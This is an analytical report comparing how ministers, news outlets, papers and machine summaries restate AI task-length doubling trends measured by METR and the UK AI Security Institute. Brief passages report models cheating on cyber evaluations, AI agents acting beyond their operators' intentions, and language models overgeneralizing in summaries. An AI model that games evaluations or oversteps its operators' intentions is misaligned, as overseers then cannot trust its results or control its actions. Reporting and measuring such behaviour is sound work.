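The reasons progress might slow appear only in the full report. Section 3.1 describes a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data that hampers steady progress. It then lists possible developments in the short, medium and long term, ending with self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology". The United Nations panel calls these trajectories "possible", but they form a single sequence in which each stage is more advanced than the last. Unlike the OECD's scenarios, the list includes no case in which progress stops.

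The table compares the four documents that extend or report a task-length trend.

| Document | Condition | Success rate | Reasons for a slowdown | Reasons for a speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, section 1.3 | The trend continues | 80% | Data, energy, chips, investment | AI research by AI |
| UK AI Security Institute, Trends Report | None, but "should not be read as a forecast" | 50% | None for this trend | None for this trend |
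| UK AI Security Institute, post on limitations | Implicit in "extrapolating" | 50% | Unforeseen bottlenecks | None for this trend |
| United Nations panel | The rate continues | None | Energy and data, in the full report only | Self-improving agents, in the full report only |

The official web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. Officials who work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish can read in their own language that AI agents will soon complete weeks of programming work if the current rate continues. To learn what might stop that from happening, they have to read the full report in English or French.

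## The British government's "doubling every four months" figure

Less than four months after AISI published its eight-month doubling time for cybersecurity tasks, British ministers announced that it had halved to four months. AISI measured it at 4.7 months in results published a month later. In September 2026, another minister told Parliament that it was five. All three ministers were citing AISI, so most of the difference lies in how they described its work.

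### The letter of April 15

AISI made the eight-month estimate in November 2025. By February 2026, its internal estimate for the period since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI did not make this public until May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, which did better on AISI's hacking tests than any earlier model.

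Eight days after that announcement, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (2026). They wrote that, in AISI's assessment, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously. They added that the "trajectory is clear" and that businesses should therefore prepare for capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year.

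The sentence before the figure refers to "AI cyber capabilities", so anyone who reads the whole paragraph will know the field. But the sentence with the figure, which people are most likely to quote, gives no field, unit, period or success rate. The doubling was in the length of the tasks that models could complete, for example from 16 minutes of an expert's time to 32. A chief executive could easily take the sentence to mean twice as many attacks, or twice as much damage, every four months, neither of which AISI had measured.

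The comparison with eight months is also imprecise. AISI had called that figure an upper bound, so the earlier pace may have been faster and the acceleration smaller. But the eight-month trend ran from early 2023 to mid-2025, so it overlaps with the newer one. If models began to improve faster in late 2024, the pace before then must have been slower than the average for the whole period, which would make the acceleration larger. AISI's May post leaves out "upper bound" too, and treats the change from eight months to 4.7 months as an acceleration.

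### What business leaders could check

Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders that AISI gives the government an "independently verified, robust assessment of current capabilities", but nobody outside government could verify the four-month figure in April. The PDF version, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), names AISI but has no footnote or link for the estimate. The government added guidance to the cover page of *AI cyber threats* on April 22 but did not add a source.

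The Mythos test that the ministers mention was already public by April 14, when the programmer Simon Willison linked to it in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* supports the claim that the model was a big step forward. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

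These results don't include a doubling time, and a reader couldn't calculate one from them, because AISI reported only success rates by difficulty level. Calculating a doubling time requires task lengths and results from a series of models. No title or summary on AISI's blog between the Trends Report and the May post mentions a doubling time either. The only AISI doubling time that a business leader could have found was eight months.

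METR's January 2026 revision estimated a similar doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023, but it concerned software tasks at 50% success. This estimate was not the source of the ministers' figure, but it made that figure more believable.

AISI had also published limits of its tests that the letter omits. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. Kendall and Jarvis did warn that "Attackers go where defences are weakest", which is consistent with the results.

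### From cyber tasks to software engineering

A week later, at a cybersecurity conference in Glasgow, Jarvis mentioned the letter but not the doubling time. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (Jarvis, 2026), he argued for the same precautions using examples of recent attacks and of what Mythos had found.

Kendall applied the figure more broadly on April 28 in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank. She spoke of "AI model capabilities now doubling every 4 months instead of every 8", without mentioning cybersecurity nearby. She then told the audience to extrapolate the trend, saying that by the end of 2027 AI "will be able to" do in hours what takes software engineers weeks.

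The word "extrapolate" at least shows that the prediction comes from a trend, which the letter doesn't make clear. But the trend came from hacking tasks, and the prediction is about software engineering. The prediction also combines how long a task takes a person with how long it takes AI. A time horizon measures only the first, so its growth can support "weeks" but can't show whether AI will need hours or days.

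Whether "weeks" follows depends on the success rate and the exact doubling time. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours for 50% success. Horizons for 80% success are typically about five times shorter, which would be 2.4 hours. The table extrapolates both horizons over the 20 months from Kendall's speech to the end of 2027 and gives the results in 40-hour working weeks.

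| Doubling time | Growth in 20 months | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32-fold | 9.6 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| 4.7 months | 19-fold | 5.7 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 8 months | 5.7-fold | 1.7 weeks | under 2 days |

At 50% success, Kendall's extrapolation holds comfortably at either of the faster rates. At 80%, it roughly holds if the doubling time is four months, but 4.7 months gives little more than one week. Listeners heard neither the success rate nor the starting point, so they couldn't tell how much depended on the rounding.

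### What AISI measured

The figure is based on tests from what AISI calls its narrow cyber suite. Each task is self-contained and requires the model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. A task may involve reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its original code. The full suite had 96 tasks by July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* They range from problems for people with a technical background but little security experience to problems for experts with more than ten years of it.

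AISI rates each task by how long it would take a cyber expert. It timed people doing just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Like METR, AISI then estimates each model's time horizon, here at 80% success, and fits an exponential curve to the results. It includes only models that were the most capable when they were released, starting with the first reasoning models in late 2024.

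The May post includes a sample sentence for reporting one result. It says that with 2.5 million tokens per task, in AISI's setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. The letter's sentence about doubling omits the success rate, the computing budget, the comparison with human experts and the limit on generalizing.

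The estimate is least certain for the longest time horizons. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six. With so few long tasks, a different selection could noticeably raise or lower the newest models' horizons.

The curve also rests on a small number of models. To check whether any one of them was responsible for the result, AISI left out each in turn and refitted the curve. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range shows only how much the result depends on any single model, so it is not a full margin of error. If the experts' time estimates are wrong, for instance, the error affects every fit. In July, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Undetected cheating could raise success rates.

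Outside data give some support to AISI's estimate of 4.7 months. AISI used METR's data on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months at 80% success since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate study of offensive cyber skills by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and found doubling times of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. AISI's estimate lies between the two recent figures, and all three are much shorter than eight months.

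The 4.7-month estimate predates Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both far exceeded the trend. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Both models are therefore at the limit of what the suite can measure. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one.

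This contrasts sharply with "The trajectory is clear", although the two statements are partly about different things. AISI considered the direction of change and the rapid growth consistent across its evidence, but it considered the rate unclear. It described its exponential curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and said the evidence does not show how the pace of progress will evolve, when AI will reach any particular level of capability, or how the results will carry over to real systems with defenders.

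AISI does look ahead at one point in its post, writing that AI cyber capabilities will remain a fast-moving target if the current rate "persists (or accelerates)". The condition allows for the trend speeding up but doesn't mention a slowdown.

### Four months, 4.7 or five

A difference of less than a month in the doubling time sounds trivial, but it compounds.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
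|---|---|---|
| 4 months (the letter) | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February) | 5.9-fold | 34-fold |
| 5 months (the September statement) | 5.3-fold | 28-fold |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |

Rounding the doubling time from 4.7 months down to four increases growth over one year by 36% and over two years by 86%. Rounding it up to five reduces growth by 10% and 19% over the same periods. The usual rule of rounding to the nearest whole number gives five, which also distorts growth less.

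Neither the letter nor AISI's post explains where the four-month figure came from. Someone may have dropped the decimal from 4.7. Or, because AISI describes 4.7 months as "around half" of its earlier estimate of eight months, someone may have halved eight.

The explanation most favorable to the ministers is that they had a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview. They cited AISI's evaluation of that model, and adding such a strong result at the end of a short trend would make the trend steeper. Leaving out a single model could move AISI's estimate by as much as 0.6 months, so adding one could plausibly bring it close to four. When AISI added Mythos Preview to its calculation from METR's software tests, the doubling time fell from 4.2 months to exactly four. But AISI's post gives no such estimate for its own cyber tasks, so the best published support for "four months" in cybersecurity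 is the calculation from METR's software tests.

Ministers kept using the four-month figure after AISI had published one of 4.7 months. On June 9, *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* referred to "some model capabilities now doubling every four months". The word "some" makes this more accurate than the April speech, because the claim no longer covers everything AI can do. The phrase still doesn't specify which capabilities she meant.

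Kendall's later essay, *24 Months*, gives no doubling time. She writes that researchers and AISI's experts all agree that AI is in "the steep part of the innovation S-curve". An S-curve eventually levels off, so the image implies that the trend could break, which the doubling figure does not, but Kendall doesn't indicate when she expects progress to slow.

### Why four months could be too slow

AISI's token limit makes the newest models look weaker than they are. AISI set the limit to compare models over time, and because without one the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit is low by the standards of real use. AISI reported in July that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, the 2.5 million tokens AISI allows would cost about $2, and a criminal gang could easily afford more.

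The token limit also makes progress look slower, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed in the summer. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% horizon from about two hours to about 14, and made the trend for models released over the previous year about 60% steeper. On a logarithmic scale, a 60% steeper slope divides the doubling time by 1.6, so 4.7 months would become about 2.9. This estimate is rough because the 60% applies to the past year's models, while the 4.7 months comes from a trend that began in late 2024.

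The reason is that longer tasks need more computing. AISI compared the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens on each task, and found that a task that takes a person twice as long needed roughly 1.6 to two times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Older models would have failed most of those tasks anyway, so the limit has little effect on their results, while newer models fail tasks they would otherwise have completed. No model finished the 20-hour network attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

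AISI concluded that the doubling rate depends partly on the computing budget and is "not a fixed property of frontier cyber progress". A doubling time is therefore incomplete without its token limit, much as a time horizon is incomplete without its success rate. Including this caveat would have strengthened the ministers' warning. Four months is shorter than the doubling time AISI had measured, but it may be longer than the doubling time for an attacker willing to spend more than a few dollars.

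Mythos Preview itself improved within weeks. The version AISI tested in April could not complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's second simulated network, which involves industrial control systems. A newer version of the same model completed "Cooling Tower" in three of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of 10, up from three. A business that waited for a more exact doubling time would have faced a growing threat in the meantime.

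The letter's advice hardly depends on the number. Kendall and Jarvis ask companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate for basic protections, and sign up for the National Cyber Security Centre's free warning service. They point out that the same measures protect against ordinary attacks. A company without backups or software updates should fix that whether task lengths grow threefold or eightfold in a year.

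The number would matter more to someone planning around a date. A tenfold increase in task length takes 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months at the letter's rate, 16 months at AISI's 4.7-month rate and 27 months at the older rate, the only one AISI had published by April. If the 4.7-month trend holds, a company that used the letter's figure would be ready about two months early, while one that kept using the older figure would be almost a year late.

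The letter's forecast of a rapid increase over the next year has held up so far. In December 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The letter gives "doubling every 4 months" as the reason for its forecast, but a reader can accept the forecast without accepting that figure.

### The September statement

On September 7, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sent Parliament a written update on a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions. *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) includes one sentence on the trend. Citing results that AISI published in May, Narayan wrote that since late 2024 the cyber tasks that frontier models could "reliably" complete had doubled in length every five months, "with most recent models substantially exceeding that trend".

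| | Letter, April | AISI's post, May | Statement, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What doubles | "frontier model capabilities" | Length of cyber tasks | Length of cyber tasks |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 4.7 months | 5 months |
| Period | None | Since late 2024 | Since late 2024 |
| Tense | "are doubling" | "had doubled" | "had doubled" |
| Success rate | None | 80% | "reliably" |
| Token limit | None | 2.5 million | None |
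| Newest models | Evidence of acceleration | Above the trend, significance unclear | Above the trend |
| Future | "The trajectory is clear" | Pace unknown | No rate given |

Narayan's sentence is only slightly longer than the letter's but much closer to the evidence, largely because of the change of tense. "Are doubling" describes an ongoing process, which most readers will assume continues next month, whereas "had doubled since late 2024" describes a finished measurement, and anyone who wants to extend it has to add the assumption that the trend will continue.

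Narayan also keeps the past trend separate from the newest results. The letter uses Mythos as evidence for a rate, whereas he gives the rate and then adds that newer models have beaten it. This makes clear that five months is the measured figure and that it may already be out of date. His claim about the future is conditional: if AI capabilities advance faster than the techniques for securing and controlling them, the result could be a significant risk to public safety and national security.

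He had an advantage over Kendall and Jarvis, because by September AISI had published a text he could follow. He also gave the month of publication, which made it easy for members of Parliament to find the original and check his wording.

Some of the precision is still missing. "Reliably" means a success rate of 80%, as it does in the International Report. "Most recent models" could mean the latest models or the majority of recent ones. AISI's comparison covered two models from April, but a reader in September might reasonably have expected newer ones. Narayan also left out AISI's doubt about whether those two models marked a lasting change. He didn't mention the token limit either, although AISI had by then reported that the trend was about 60% steeper with a larger budget. His five months is a fair rounding of what AISI published in May, but the same tests would probably show faster improvement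 if AISI let the models use more computing power.

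## How other politicians, news reports and machine summaries restate the trends

In April 2026, the ministers' letter was journalists' only source for the four-month doubling time, because AISI did not publish its own estimate until May. The letter refers to "AI cyber capabilities" in one sentence and gives the doubling time of "frontier model capabilities" in the next. Journalists therefore had to include the context from the first sentence for readers to learn that the figure was about hacking.

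### Seven accounts of one letter

Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* repeats the letter's statement that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every four months". Just before that, it quotes the letter on Mythos's skill at "cyber offence", but it leaves out the sentence about cyber capabilities in general. *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), a notice from the technology trade association techUK, also uses the phrase "frontier model capabilities". The trade publication IoT Insider widens this to "AI capability".

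Other writers restore the field to which the doubling applies. Quinn, in *UK Ministers Sound Alarm Over “Superhacker” AIs*, merges the letter's two sentences, so that cyber capabilities double. Bira, an association of independent retailers, does the same. IT Security Guru (2026) quotes Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, who specifies "in cyber offence". The same wording appears in *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk*, a short summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, and probably came from Patel or from a story that quoted him.

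| Account | What doubles every four months | Source credited |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Weekly | "frontier model capabilities" | AISI |
| techUK | "frontier model capabilities" | AISI's "latest report" |
| IoT Insider | "AI capability" | "Officials" |
| Quinn | "AI cyber capabilities" | AISI's testing |
| Bira | "AI cyber capabilities" | The government |
| IT Security Guru | "frontier AI capabilities in cyber offence" | AISI, as quoted by Patel |
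| daily.dev | "frontier AI capabilities in cyber offence" | AISI |

Seven accounts are too few to estimate how often the press loses a qualification, but in these seven, copying was no safer than paraphrasing. Two of the three accounts that did not name the field had repeated the letter's own phrase. The writers who kept it had read the whole paragraph and put it in their own words. The letter's wording is therefore mostly to blame. One more word in the sentence with the figure would have kept the qualification in any quotation of that sentence. The letter also left out the length of task, the success rate and the period, so no writer could restore them.

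techUK's version has a problem of its own. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that AISI "assess" the doubling time to be four months, which techUK turned into a finding of AISI's latest report. No such report existed, and the only doubling time AISI had published was eight months. "Officials", in IoT Insider, is vaguer but closer to the truth. IoT Insider also writes "roughly every four months", a hedge that the letter lacks and that fits AISI's measurement of 4.7 months.

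### News about the International Report and METR's chart

A news story can also omit the projections altogether. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology site heise online, reports rapid progress over the past year in mathematics, programming and science, and adds that performance remains uneven. It includes neither the International Report's projection of days-long software tasks nor its range of outcomes for 2030. The article makes no false forecast, but its readers don't learn that the International Report treats both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration as plausible.

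The International Report is about "general-purpose AI", meaning systems such as ChatGPT that people can use for many kinds of task. In several places, the English version of the heise article calls this "general artificial intelligence", which is easy to confuse with artificial general intelligence. One sentence says that general artificial intelligence has improved rapidly since last year, which reads as if artificial general intelligence already existed. heise translated the article from German "with technical assistance", so either the original writer or the translation software could have caused the confusion.

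METR's chart has drawn more coverage than any official projection. *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News story that the radio station Coast FM republished, attributes to METR the claim that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The story mentions software before and after this sentence, but it doesn't give the 50% success rate until 13 paragraphs later.

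From that point on, the story is unusually careful. It explains that a model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, and that even an 80% success rate would not be close to enough to fully automate work in a company. Joel Becker of METR says he is "increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there". The story then overcorrects, stating that AI progress might be speeding up but "could just as easily be slowing down". METR's measurements were uncertain, but they did not make the two possibilities equally likely, and Becker told Sky News that progress appeared to be accelerating.

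According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), technology optimists have used the chart to claim that artificial general intelligence is close, people worried about AI safety have used it as evidence of coming catastrophe, and chief executives have changed their strategies in response, because AI might replace whole departments. The chart supports none of these conclusions by itself, because it covers programming and AI research and doesn't measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover. The Star also cites an MIT Technology Review article that called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI".

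MIT Technology Review returned to the subject in November, when METR released its updated tests. According to Newsroom America, the magazine attributed the misreadings to the complexity of METR's measures. Newsroom America compiled its account from two of its own digests of the magazine's article, and it gives the original chart's doubling time as four months instead of seven. The mistake could have entered at any step between METR's data and this account, and a reader who sees only the final version can't tell which.

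### "Over three times more capable each year"

Academic papers can also restate a trend more broadly. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that developing advanced AI in an economy devoted to growth increases its risks. They use METR's 2019–2025 data at 80% success, with a doubling time of about seven months, to conclude that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year". They extrapolate that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

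The arithmetic is correct, since doubling every seven months means growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year, but the paper applies that factor to the wrong quantity. METR measured only the length of tasks, which the paper describes first as "task difficulty", then as "AI capabilities", and finally as how capable AI systems are. *METR Time Horizons*, the commentary on METR's revised tasks, correctly states that time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year.

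Capability has no natural unit, so a claim that one model is three times as capable as another depends entirely on the scale. The figures of 5,000 and 200 imply that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. But O'Neill and colleagues also describe a framework that scores AI across ten cognitive domains, and on that framework GPT-5's score of 57% is about twice GPT-4's 27%. On the combined benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5's score is 1.7 times GPT-4's, and that ratio would change if the researchers had set the scale's zero point elsewhere.

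A longer time horizon also doesn't raise a model's success rate by the same factor. Take a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and suppose that, on METR's curve, β equals 1. If the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year while β stays the same, the success rates change as follows:

| Time the task takes a person | Success rate now | Success rate after a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 67% | 87% | 1.3-fold |
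| 10 hours | 17% | 40% | 2.4-fold |
| 100 hours | 2% | 6% | 3.1-fold |

The success rate nearly triples only on tasks that the model still almost always fails. For an employer whose work consists of one-hour tasks, the improvement is useful but doesn't make the model three times as good.

Even the factor of 3.3 for task length depends on which tasks the testers choose. METR (2026) acknowledged in its January note that the set of possible tasks it draws from is not very well defined, so different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends.

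O'Neill and colleagues caution that it "remains to be seen" whether the exponential trend applies to real-world tasks. This doubt is important, but resolving it would not make the claim correct. If the trend fully applied to real work, AI could complete tasks that take people 5,000 times as long as those GPT-4 could manage, which is different from being 5,000 times as capable.

The paper's growth rate may be too low for task length, since METR's recent trends are faster. Its broader argument depends only on progress being rapid, so dropping the multiples would barely weaken it.

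### Officials and central bankers

The White House also cites such trends in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President. The chapter states that many of the AI metrics it discusses "are doubling every few months" and concludes that future AI "will likely be very different" from what exists now. It does not make this prediction conditional on the trends continuing. However, "likely" is a hedge, and the prediction is so vague that it would probably hold even if progress slowed considerably.

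A White House economic paper from January was more specific. According to AI News, it reported that training compute had grown roughly fourfold a year since 2010 and that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every seven months for six years. The task-length claim describes a past measurement and gives the period it covers. However, AI News's account includes no success rate or field of work for that claim, so "tasks" could mean anything from programming to nursing.

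Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, specified that the trend concerned software tasks in *Agents of change*, a speech at a central banking conference in Portugal (Breeden, 2026). She said that the length of "software task" that AI could complete doubled roughly every seven months in 2019 and around every four months in 2024. She added that recent advances in finding cyber vulnerabilities suggest the pace "may now be faster still".

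She gets the dates slightly wrong, because METR's seven-month doubling time is an average over several years from 2019, not the pace in 2019, and she omits the success rate. She also broadens the result into an exponential increase "in capability". But she says only that this increase "appears" to be accelerating, and she doesn't project the trend to a future date. Her conclusion, that central banks should prepare for more surprises, is modest and would be sensible at either doubling time.

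In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, kept the qualifications by presenting three scenarios instead of relying on a single trend. In one, AI spreads gradually, as electricity and personal computers did. In another, capabilities grow exponentially, businesses adopt AI extremely quickly, and many people lose their jobs. In the third, progress stalls, perhaps because developers run out of training data, electricity or capital.

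Barr warns that a lack of capital could break the trend, a risk that the International Report's executive summary leaves out. He cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion in new debt over five years, and says an AI bust could abruptly end the needed investment. This emphasis makes sense for a central banker, since in this scenario the main danger shifts from the labor market to the financial system.

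Barr gave no probabilities for his scenarios, but he said research so far was more consistent with gradual adoption, without ruling out the more extreme outcomes. The scenarios don't show whether AI will soon complete week-long tasks, because they combine AI's abilities with how quickly businesses adopt it.

He cites METR's original study in a footnote to a sentence about AI changing the pace of coding, especially at the biggest technology companies. METR measured which test tasks models could complete, not how quickly companies write software. Even when a speaker leaves out the doubling time, citing the study this way can make it seem to cover more than METR measured.

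### Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), the president of the European Commission said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." This is the best-known political claim from outside Britain about the pace of AI, and it did not come from a trend line.

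Von der Leyen gave the speech on May 20, 2025, so "next year" meant 2026. She was arguing for a more flexible budget, and she said in her next sentence that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle. The example suits that argument because it shows an old expectation failing, but she replaced that expectation with an equally specific one and stated it without conditions or any sign of doubt.

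This is a forecast, not an extrapolation, because she named no measured quantity, past period or growth rate. The two dates show a change in what people expected, which can happen without any measurement of AI, though they may look like points on a trend line. She also did not define "human reasoning", so nobody can say exactly what would make the forecast right or wrong.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organization, asked the Commission for the evidence behind its forecast. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that the Commission took about three months to answer. The Commission said it had relied on its services' professional knowledge and on scientific literature, and it named four experts: Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The last three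 run companies that profit from high expectations of AI.

On November 10, 2025, 73 scientists published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the remark (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later, the letter had more than 200 signatories (Shrishak and Birhane, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025). The scientists called the executives' statements marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology" (text reproduced in a Czech blog post by peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025).

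Their objection to the sources is strong, because people who sell AI have a reason to predict rapid progress, but it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The letter's sentence about the Commission's sources names Amodei, Huang and Altman but omits Bengio, the only academic of the four. Including him would have weakened the charge that the Commission had listened only to the industry, although it would not have supplied the missing evidence.

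Some outlets also made the remark stronger when they repeated it. Von der Leyen had said that AI would "approach" human reasoning. In MLex's summary, she claims that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning, and L'Indipendente's Italian translation makes the same change. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* keeps "approach".

A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only pointing out that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This defense has some support, because the speech used the word "approach" rather than "reach". The spokesperson also said, sensibly, that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios, but the speech had offered only one.

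There was better evidence for the spokesperson's point. O'Neill and colleagues report that in 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the first "general AI system" in 2062, and that by April 2026 the forecast was 2032. The expected date had moved decades earlier, but not as early as 2026.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, went further and claimed that machines already surpass humans in intelligence. Shrishak and Birhane, who quote him, object that he gave no evidence. His statement describes the present instead of projecting a trend, so it has no "if" that could be omitted when others repeat it.

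### How often press releases and news stories exaggerate

These examples show how a qualification can disappear, but not how often it happens. The best-known measurements come from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers they described and the 668 news stories that resulted. The study counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the claims in the scientific paper.

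| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, if the press release exaggerated | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

When a press release exaggerated, the odds that a news story did too were 6.5 times higher for advice, 20 times higher for causal claims and 56 times higher for animal research. The last figure is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 15 to 211). Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases attracted more coverage.

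The study was observational, so it can't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may have independently exaggerated the same findings. But the pattern is strong enough to suggest that much of the distortion people blame on reporters is already present in what institutions send them. The accounts of the April letter also suggest this, although some of those writers corrected the ministers' sentence instead of repeating it.

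The percentages themselves don't apply to government documents on AI. Ministers' letters and international reports go through different checks from university press releases, and journalists may treat ministers with more suspicion. The kinds of exaggeration also differ. Applying AI test results to real work is most like applying animal results to people, since both extend findings from a controlled setting to the one readers care about. The study has no equivalent to dropping "if this trend continues". Journalists covering health research can usually compare the press release with a published paper, but reporters covering the April letter could not make such a comparison.

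### What language models leave out

Many people now learn about official reports from machine summaries. The Commission may also have used a chatbot to prepare its reply about von der Leyen's sources. RTÉ reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Ombudsman after finding that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in the reply. This doesn't show that a chatbot wrote the reply or that the reply was wrong.

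In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama, for claims broader than those in the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for three changes: dropping the limits on whom or what a result applies to, turning a past result into a present-tense generalization, and turning a description into a recommendation.

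DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries written by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the models were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralize as when they got a plain request for a summary.

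The change of tense matters especially for AI trends. A summary that changed "had doubled" in Narayan's statement to Parliament to "doubles" would present a past trend as a continuing one, an error he avoided, even if every number in the summary were correct.

Peters and Chin-Yee's rates are less useful as a guide to machine summaries today, because the models they tested date from early 2025 or before and current ones are far more capable. Greater capability alone may not reduce overgeneralization, though, since the newer models in the study tended to overgeneralize more than the older ones. The texts were scientific papers, mostly without projections, so the study can't show how often a model drops a condition about the future. It also doesn't show that machines do worse than the press, because people with expert knowledge wrote the human summaries used for comparison, not reporters on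 a deadline.

A summary also can't preserve a qualification that its source lacks. For example, the United Nations panel's executive summary gives no success rate, so a chatbot that summarizes it faithfully won't give one either.

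## How the extrapolations compare with what happened

Readers who never see "if this trend continues" aren't warned that the trend can change. In 2026, the trend in AI models' time horizons on software tasks probably did change. The horizons grew faster than the International Report's seven-month doubling time implied, and by May, METR's tasks were too short to measure how much faster.

### Projected and measured horizons

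The table starts at the end of 2025 with the time horizons that Bengio and colleagues report (2.5 hours at 50% success and 30 minutes at 80%) and doubles both every seven months. The last column gives the longest horizon METR had published by each date, with its 95% confidence interval.

| End of | Trend at 80% success | Trend at 50% success | Measured at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 40 minutes | 3.4 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66), Claude Opus 4.6 |
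| June 2026 | 54 minutes | 4.5 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55), Claude Mythos Preview |
| September 2026 | 73 minutes | 6.1 hours | no new measurement on these tasks |
| December 2026 | 98 minutes | 8.2 hours | no new measurement on these tasks |

Cotra gives the figures for Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, gives the figures for Mythos Preview. Taken at face value, they show much faster progress than the trend implied. Even the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is above the trend's level for the end of the year.

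However, the comparison exaggerates the gap in two ways. One is the starting date. The International Report's figures closely match METR's results for GPT-5, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives as two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a trend that starts from its results should include almost five more months of growth by any date in 2026.

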